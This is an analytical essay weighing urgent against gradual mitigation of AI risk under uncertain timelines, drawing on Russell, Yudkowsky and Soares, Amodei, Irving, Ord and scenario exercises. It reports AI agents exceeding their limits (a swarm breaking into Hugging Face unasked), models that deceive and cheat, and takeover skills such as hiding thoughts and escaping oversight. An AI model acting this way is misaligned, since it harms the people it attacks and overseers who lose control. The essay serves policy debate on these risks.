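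The argument also depends on the measure reducing the danger enough to justify its cost, a premise its advocates often leave unstated. Without it, the other premises show only that people should do something soon.

*AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, a 2026 opinion article in Daily Maverick, summarises the argument. It cites two reports from November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous rate. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. The writer concedes that these forecasters are a small group whose models "may well be wrong", but asks why so many plans assume that decades remain.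 The forecasts need only be credible enough that a government cannot dismiss them, because institutions take so long to build.

### Russell's message from an alien civilisation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made a version of the argument that applies even if advanced AI is decades away. In *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether people would simply tell the aliens to call when they got here. In Russell's later versions, humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

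Alexander used his starship to examine whether not knowing the visitors' intentions is reassuring. Russell examines whether it is reassuring that a threat is decades away, and his argument depends almost entirely on how long preparation takes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagined an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

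Russell's analogy of an alien message leaves out some of the doubts about AI. The recipients know that someone is coming, whereas a person can reasonably doubt that superintelligence is possible. The recipients also cannot change the arrival date, but people could delay AI because it arrives only if they build it. And because the recipients know almost nothing about the visitors, they have more reason to do research and planning than to build any specific defence.

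### Yudkowsky and Soares on outcomes and dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some things about the future are easy to predict even though others are nearly impossible. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to trace the path of each molecule. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the date of superintelligence hard to predict and its outcome easy. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that nobody can calculate in advance "what happens when" and that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, but he called everyone's death the obvious result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions.

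Advocates of urgency are therefore uncertain only about dates, and their case depends mainly on the harm being permanent. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. If nobody can tell which model will cross the threshold, nobody can plan to stop at the one before it, so they want to halt now.

One weakness of the comparison with melting ice is that people know from experience that ice melts, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Confidence in disaster therefore has to come from a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, which other researchers dispute. The outcome may also depend on when superintelligence arrives. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, Soares described alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve, but said that it will take time, which is scarce because laboratories see themselves as locked in a race. If so, the outcome depends on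 how much alignment research people finish before superintelligence arrives, and disaster may be much easier to predict for an arrival in 2028 than for one in 2060.

### Why the window for action may close

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, is the clearest recent attempt to argue for urgency on the basis of admitted uncertainty. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

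In an intelligence explosion, AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced models. Once an AI system can do that work as well as an expert, a company can run many copies at once and gain the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies help build a successor that is better at research. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) cites early signs of this in its summary of the paper. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

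Chan and colleagues say only that automated research "might soon" trigger an intelligence explosion, and that "much uncertainty" remains. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they list several things that could prevent one: companies might run short of computing power, some research tasks might resist automation, each further gain might take more research than the last, and training runs might take too long. They are also tentative about dates. The firmest estimate Stan quotes comes from some extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Russian newspaper MK (2026), in *AI's godfathers warn of a headlong "intelligence explosion"*, reports that even the effects are uncertain, since a new technology may have to wait for people to build its supply chains.

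Other researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects their arguments. Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though outsiders cannot check the company data behind that figure.

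The paper's case for haste is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Olson reports a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, and the acceleration lasted the eighteen months a legislature might need to pass a law, AI would advance in that time by almost twenty years at the old pace. According to GovAI's summary, people might also have little or no oversight of research done by AI, so a system could escape their control for good. A company or country could also turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and others might then be unable to hold it to any rules.

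In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for their research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had already applied this reasoning to many problems besides misaligned AI, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. They expected hard-to-reverse decisions to come in rapid succession, without time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Popper's piecemeal engineering would not work under those conditions, because it requires seeing the result of one change before making the next.

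Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments:

- See what is happening inside the companies. Auditors would work inside them, and the companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.
- Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and tools for verifying an international slowdown if countries later agree to one.
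- Prepare society for the effects. Governments would write emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, upheaval in the labour market and loss of control over AI. Citizens and other branches of government would get the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

Much of this is preparation, including giving governments the ability to shut down an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the reporting duties and most of the emergency plans. They would be more likely to object to the speed limit, because it would restrict companies before anyone had demonstrated the harm. The paper's "might soon" is enough to justify writing an emergency plan, but a binding speed limit needs a stronger argument about how likely an explosion is and whether the limit would work.

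### Irving on disputes that may stay open

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, goes further than Chan and colleagues. On 3 October 2026, he wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) that there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

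Irving uses 50% as a rough figure to convey that several fundamental disputes about AI remain open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course. If he is right, gradual mitigation loses one of its two essential premises, which is that useful evidence will appear before the worst of the harm. He also thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination among AI agents. Irving considers these skills close to what companies already train their models to do.

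A figure that mainly expresses ignorance is weak evidence of danger. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Hinton once gave the same 50% "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". But Irving's case for acting would still hold if the figure were lower. It depends more on his prediction that the disputes won't be settled in the time available. That prediction could also be wrong, since new evidence in the summer of 2026 changed the mind of at least one person with the power to act on it.

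### Amodei on what extra time would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was contributing more and more to building its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

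He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Looking for dangerous behaviour in the models of that period seemed to him like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn from them. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

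Amodei's approach is closer to gradual mitigation than his tone suggests. He waited, saw evidence and changed his recommendation, much as Dean Ball did on California's AI bills. He argues for speed because he thinks models now improve too fast for safety research to keep up. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that laws are slow too, so companies should voluntarily set common standards in the meantime.

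Amodei adds that an early start helps only if there is useful work to do, a condition the four premises omit. Cowen made the same point when he suggested that nobody can make AI safer before seeing more progress. This is a good objection to a pause meant to give researchers time to experiment on models too weak for them to learn much from, but it does not apply to recruiting inspectors or passing a law to protect whistleblowers, since neither requires studying a capable model.

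### From audits to a worldwide ban

Others who think time is short propose different measures. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when it matters most. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that governments must forbid superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues.

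| | What they ask for | What their case mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Serious research well before arrival | Long lead times |
| Chan and colleagues | Auditors, means of restraint and emergency plans | A window that may close once an explosion begins |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits on pace | Models improving faster than safety research |
| Christiano | A slowdown now, to prepare for a harder stop | The lead time of security and governance |
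| AI Futures Project | No superintelligence before 2040 | A high probability for the near years |
| Irving | A pause now | Disputes that researchers will not settle in time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide halt | Permanent harm and a predictable outcome |
| Miotti | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Permanent harm |

Amodei and Miotti disagree mainly about what would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would include speed limits, but he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Miotti thinks no human could control a superintelligence. If so, a slower route to one would only postpone the disaster.

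They also disagree about whether a halt is practical. Irving told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down if they all agreed, though he thought that agreement would be hard to reach. Someone can accept all four premises and still choose any row of the table. To choose among them, a government also needs to know whether alignment is solvable, how quickly rivals would catch up, and whether anyone could enforce the rules.

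### Would the argument justify haste over any catastrophe?

Critics can object that the argument would justify too much. Nobody knows when the next supervolcano will erupt, shelters and food reserves take years to build, and the deaths would be permanent. By the same reasoning, we would seem to need a crash programme against volcanoes, and another against every other imaginable disaster. Money and attention are limited, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, worries that alarm about AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

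The premise about the near years excludes most of these cases. Geologists do not put a substantial probability on a supervolcanic eruption within the next decade, and no informed person gives any probability to the novelist's inventions. But this reply makes the argument depend heavily on the probabilities that AI researchers state, and the researchers have nothing like a geological record to support their estimates. Harford cites a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 0.5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. A 0.4% chance would still mean four million expected deaths, which is ample reason to pay for auditors but a much weaker reason for a worldwide ban.

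A better reply is to estimate how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that AI has a 5% chance of ending in ruin and that a five-year pause would reduce it to 4%. The author thinks the pause would clearly be worthwhile, even though people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. If ruin means the death of all eight billion people, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. A five-year delay would lead to more deaths than that only if AI would otherwise have prevented over 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of all deaths worldwide.

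By this calculation, a pause can be justified even if the risk of ruin is below 50%. But the result depends heavily on how much the pause is assumed to reduce that risk. If a pause in one country handed the lead to a less careful one, the risk might rise from 5% to 6%, and the same calculation would count against pausing. Likewise, the argument supports urgent action on other catastrophes, such as volcanic eruptions, only if someone can name a measure that would help at a reasonable price.

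### The cost of false alarms

Opponents of urgent measures on AI fear a loss of trust like the one that followed the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Health officials feared that a new strain would cause a pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that people have warned of human extinction through AI for years, notably in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) calls the record of predictions about disruptive technologies "abysmal" and advises readers to ask who gains from an alarming forecast, especially when it comes from a company about to go public.

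Defenders can reply that officials who act on a 10% risk should expect no disaster nine times out of ten, so a false alarm is poor evidence that the decision was wrong. But voters may not see it that way, and advocates weaken their position when they attach short deadlines to their warnings. Amodei's window of six to twelve months ends in September 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. If those dates pass uneventfully, opponents will quote them for a long time, even though Amodei wrote only about what a swarm could be capable of. Chan and colleagues take less risk by writing "might soon", but no event could show that they were wrong.

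Some precautions also do less harm than others if they prove unnecessary. In 1976 the virologist Albert Sabin came to favour stockpiling the vaccine and injecting people only if the virus spread. The government would still have spent money on a pandemic that never came, but it would have harmed far fewer people and could have begun injections quickly if the virus had returned. An emergency plan for cyberattacks is similar, because it harms nobody if the danger never comes. A long pause that turned out to be unnecessary would do more harm, and it could make the public less willing to accept another pause.

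### Could warnings speed up a race?

Fear of falling behind a rival can lead people to build the technology they fear. In 1939, physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The United States went on to build one, while Germany never came close. A warning that transformative AI may arrive within years likewise gives every government reason to think its rivals might soon have it. GovAI acknowledges in its summary that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

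The first reactions to Amodei's essay fit this worry. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xi had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. Companies face a similar problem. Amodei admits in his November essay that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

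However, AI companies were already racing for commercial reasons, and they have their own measurements of how fast their models are improving. If independent researchers did not publish their short timelines, the companies would lose little information, but legislators and the public would lose a great deal, including the main reason to prepare.

The effect of a warning probably depends on what it contains besides a date. Miotti tells governments that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every country, including the one that built it. A president who believed this would see no advantage in building it first, while one who heard only that superintelligence was close would have good reason to hurry. Some measures can also help without requiring either side to give up its position. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China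 for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use it to warn the other about a rogue system without slowing its own research.

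## The case for planning across early and late dates

Gradual mitigation is safest if transformative AI is decades away, but urgent mitigation is easiest to defend if it is a few years away. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks nobody has enough evidence to choose between those dates. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), he recommends using probability distributions that stretch from the next few years to late in the century or beyond. He thinks society should therefore spread its efforts, so that some would pay off if AI comes early and others if it comes late.

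### How wide the distributions are

Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold as a planning deadline because projects that finish later will probably face serious disruption. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. His forecast resembles that of the imaginary Anna, but with a longer tail of late dates.

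He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people in several fields disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to believe that almost everyone outside it sees things less clearly than they do. And the forecasters associated with an early or late date often have wide distributions themselves.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he puts only 27% of the probability by then, with the rest spread over many later years. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term.

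| When the AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

An official who planned only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, would ignore 65% of the probability.

Ord suspects that people disagree about timelines partly because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. Someone worried about AI says it could transform the world within a few years, a sceptic says ten or twenty years is more likely, and by Ord's own estimates both are right. In 2023, Kokotajlo and fellow forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

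### Two mistakes in government

Ord expects many ministers who hear about this uncertainty to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She carries on as if it will not erupt, because the experts find that outcome credible too. The evidence does not rule out her assumption, but she has treated an 80% chance as a certainty.

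In July 2026, Ord described a town threatened by a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan immediately. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted the time in which it could have built the earthworks. The town can start on both before it knows which experts are right.

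The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it very probably won't until the events are upon us, when only crude emergency measures will remain. A minister who waits is therefore, in effect, choosing to rely on those measures.

That is itself a forecast, and people have learned something from waiting. Over about five years, Metaculus's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. But this supports Ord's case more than it weakens it, because someone who had waited through those years would have a much earlier median forecast but still no reliable date, and would have lost that time.

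### When a slow project is worth starting

A project that takes years can be worth starting even if AI might arrive before it is finished. Ord once thought it would be pointless to write another book, because a book needs about five years from the first plan to any real influence. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless once such AI arrived, its expected value is still about 80% of what it would be if he were sure of finishing in time.

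The same calculation applies to public projects. Suppose a department can either publish safety guidance in a few months, which would do one unit of good, or build an inspectorate in five years, which would do three. Ord's figures give the inspectorate an 80% chance of being ready in time, so it is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 units. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies that it would come too late about half the time, which still leaves it worth about 1.5 units. A five-year project would need to do only 1.25 times as much good as the quick one to match it on Ord's forecast, and about twice as much on Kokotajlo's. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI arriving first.

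The sum leaves out how many other people are doing similar work. Ord expects AI safety to attract far more attention later, so an extra person helps more now, and he thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. If hardly anyone else were writing safety guidance, the guidance might be worth three units instead of one, which would make it worth more than the inspectorate.

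Ord supports his view with projects that had time to grow. In 2009, he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow work can have very large effects, but they are successes chosen in hindsight, and Ord does not say how many new fields and movements failed.

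Late arrival would also change what is politically possible. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, and mass unemployment may have made slowing AI popular. Ord therefore wants some people to work on ideas that look hopeless today. One is a treaty in which the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence, which many people dismiss because neither side could check the other's compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers solved a similar problem by sawing bombers in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord suggests the United States and China could destroy equal numbers of AI chips. He thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time.

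He favours a moratorium on superintelligence, so planning across many dates has not led him to compromise on how strict measures should be. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by default, whereas someone has to argue for ending a moratorium.

Ord believes that governments hedge too little against early arrival. He would give the early years somewhat more weight than their probability alone warrants, because society will be least prepared then. He worries that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early date, though he admits that he does not know everything they are working on. He does not want each person to hedge, but he sees a danger in everyone making the same bet. In his view, someone who can achieve something this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to lead an important institution in ten years should not give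 that up.

### Two earlier papers on timing

Ord had worked on the question before. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord asked which work people should do first when a danger may be decades away. Some work loses value if people do it early, because they are "nearsighted" about the future. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, and then find that companies built another kind or would have solved the problem themselves. Other work gains value by coming early:

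- Changing course helps more the sooner people do it.
- Training pays off for the rest of a career.
- An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to go through a long series of stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on setting direction, training and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. He guessed that research on specific risks done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while growth might be worth ten times as much. These illustrative figures relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule research on specific risks should now get a larger share of the effort.

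*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to begin some direct research anyway. If AI comes early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra person makes more difference. Ord accepted this argument in a note to his paper.

Cotton-Barratt compared work that helps if human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work that helps if it arrives in the 50 years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher adds about ten times as much in the smaller group. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated four ratios for him.

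| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work for early arrival to its usefulness for late arrival | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work that late arrival will receive to total for early arrival | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past work on late arrival to past work on early arrival | 3 | 1 to 10 |

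His first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Multiplying the first three ratios then gives the value of extra work on early arrival relative to late arrival, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work on early arrival is about three times as valuable, even though early arrival is much less likely.

In the second model, today's work attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. A 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives, whether that is early or late, so work on early arrival no longer has the advantage of adding to a smaller total. The value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is the first ratio times the last, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

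Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and weakly favoured more work on early arrival. He also suggested separate efforts for the two cases instead of one strategy for both.

The results depend heavily on the estimates used. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Ord's current distribution gives at least 50% to the next 20 years and at most 40% to the following 50, a ratio of 1.25 or more. With the other medians unchanged, both models would now favour work on early arrival, by factors of at least 19 and 4. But many more people now work on AI safety, and if Ord is right that they concentrate on early dates, the third and fourth ratios have fallen. Measuring how far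 they have fallen would require a count of how many people are working on each scenario.

### Scenario exercises in Britain and at the OECD

Some governments plan for several futures without estimating how likely each one is. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five. The office's staff started from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. They left out British government action so that officials could add a policy to each scenario and see what it changes.

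The Office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they test one policy against all five scenarios, asking what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and which actions are useful in more than one scenario. In the third exercise, they add an unexpected shock and see whether the plan still works.

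Suppose a ministry wants to retrain office workers to supervise AI systems. The training would be useful in the Slow Burn scenario, where progress slows and many office workers spend their days managing AI agents, and in Augmented Growth, where humans stay involved in most tasks. But in Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and its nominal supervisors mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The new jobs in that scenario need manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Testing the plan against all three scenarios would lead the ministry to add courses in care work or construction, or at least to keep the supervision course short.

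*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves. It rates AI in each scenario on nine scales, including language, creativity and the handling of physical objects, and adds variants such as AI that works only in digital environments. The scenarios are offered as a baseline for policy, so a government has to check whether its own policy would still work at each level of AI ability. The two sets correspond roughly as follows.

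| AI in 2030 | OECD scenario | British scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| About as capable as in 2025 | Progress Stalls | None |
| A useful assistant that needs clear tasks and guidance | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Able to do much professional work on a computer | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| As good as human experts or better at most cognitive tasks | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

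Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to discount any of the four scenarios, including a halt in progress. Capabilities keep rising in every scenario from the Government Office for Science, so a British ministry that used only those scenarios would never test a policy against a plateau.

Both exercises help officials find policies that fail in some plausible future. They help less with budgeting, because a ministry cannot decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off without some idea of how likely it is. A minister could also read all five scenarios and plan for the most comfortable one, which is the mistake Ord's mayor made. Both sets of scenarios also stop at 2030, apart from short British sketches of the decade after, while Ord thinks transformative AI will most likely come later.

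### Measures that both camps accept

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two other authors of *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The three had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Despite this, all five supported the following measures:

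- Invest in research on aligning current and future AI, including ways to read a model's reasoning and to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to check.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and develop controls that work even if alignment fails.
- Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models during and after training.
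- Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers, and have developers publish detailed reasons for believing that their systems are safe.
- Build enough technical expertise in government to track AI and evaluate models.
- Let useful AI spread through the economy, including to people who defend against cyberattacks.
- Watch for rapid improvement in secret, and make sure that news of capabilities, safety methods and accidents quickly reaches the public.

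They also planned to develop measurements that would show early on which of their two futures was arriving.

The list is useful because officials can adopt it without first deciding which timeline is right. But it covers mostly early and mild measures, and the dispute over drastic ones remains unresolved. It includes no pause, no limit on the speed of progress and no rule on open models. The two sides also still disagree about how far to rely on controls outside the model once AI becomes superhuman.

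### Whether a mixed plan would be too weak

A plan that spreads preparation across every scenario may do too little for any of them. If the town can afford only an evacuation plan and half of its earthworks, the lava will flow around the half it built. Cotton-Barratt's models leave out such cases because he assumes that the first unit of effort does the most good. When a measure needs a minimum size to work, a government should pay for all of it or spend the money on something else.

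Ord's advice to specialise avoids the problem for people and organisations, since each can commit fully to one date, but it does not help with decisions that bind everyone. A moratorium that covered half of the leading companies might just give the other half the lead. Most of the measures in the joint statement are cheap enough for a government to adopt in full, so the objection is stronger against expensive or restrictive ones.

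### Measures that help at one date and harm at another

Planning is also harder for AI than in the volcano example, because some measures that help if AI arrives early can do harm if it arrives late, whereas an evacuation plan does not weaken the earthworks. American controls on chip exports may slow China down if transformative AI arrives in 2028. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, and Ord calculates that by 2035 they will have had 13 years to develop it. Similarly, the influence that Anthropic gains by staying ahead may justify speeding up the field if powerful AI is imminent anyway, but probably not if it is decades away.

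Adding other measures to a portfolio does not remove these harms, so officials have to estimate whether the benefit outweighs them. Suppose export controls would lower the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points if transformative AI came before 2035, and raise it by one point if it came later. The controls would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of arrival before 2035 were above 25%. On Ord's distribution, that chance is between 20% and 50%, so he would probably accept the controls, while someone whose distribution was also broad but had a median of 2060 might reject them. Congress could limit the harm the controls would do if AI arrived late by making them expire in 2030 unless it voted to renew them.

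## How far ahead AI can be forecast

With the invented figures in the last example, Congress should keep its export controls only if transformative AI is more than 25% likely to arrive before 2035. That test is useful only if someone can estimate that probability with some accuracy nine years ahead. According to one old argument, nobody can, at least for anything that depends on new knowledge.

### Popper on what nobody can predict

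Karl Popper, who advised reformers to change one institution at a time, made this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, whose followers claim to know where history is heading.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
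3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper justified by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As Mises Wire explains his reasoning, people who could predict future knowledge would already have it. A blog post on the argument, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

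This argument works well against predictions of what an invention will contain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and a researcher who had described it accurately in 2010 would have invented it earlier. Nobody can now describe how an AI system of 2040 will work if its design depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

Popper's argument is weaker against predictions of dates and of measured performance, because these don't have to specify what will be discovered. A drug company can't name the molecule that will cure a disease, but it can use its record of past trials to estimate the chance that one of its candidates will reach patients within ten years. Chip makers planned for decades around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, without knowing how engineers would build the later chips.

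Popper accepted part of this, writing in the same preface that his argument against predicting historical developments applies only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. AI depends heavily on new knowledge, so his argument applies more strongly to it than to a forecast of the number of schoolchildren in 2035. Researchers who don't know which ideas are missing can't count them, so a forecast based on the number of obstacles left is weak. But a forecaster such as Ord, whose 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, claims no knowledge of the missing ideas. We need a track record to judge whether probabilities like his are accurate, because Popper's argument doesn't settle that.

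### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that he could learn little from past exercises, mostly because of how people had made and recorded their forecasts.

Many forecasts were too vague to mark. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do little else, so a judge could reasonably mark the forecast right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to mark, because it can be compared with the true figure of about 370.

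Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who later tried to check this found two sources, neither with figures for 2000. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, so it is hard to tell whether those who were right half the time were well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence, or overconfident, having claimed 90%. Hardly anyone recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted at the time, so it is also hard to tell impressive forecasts from easy ones. The forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since usually nobody planned to check.

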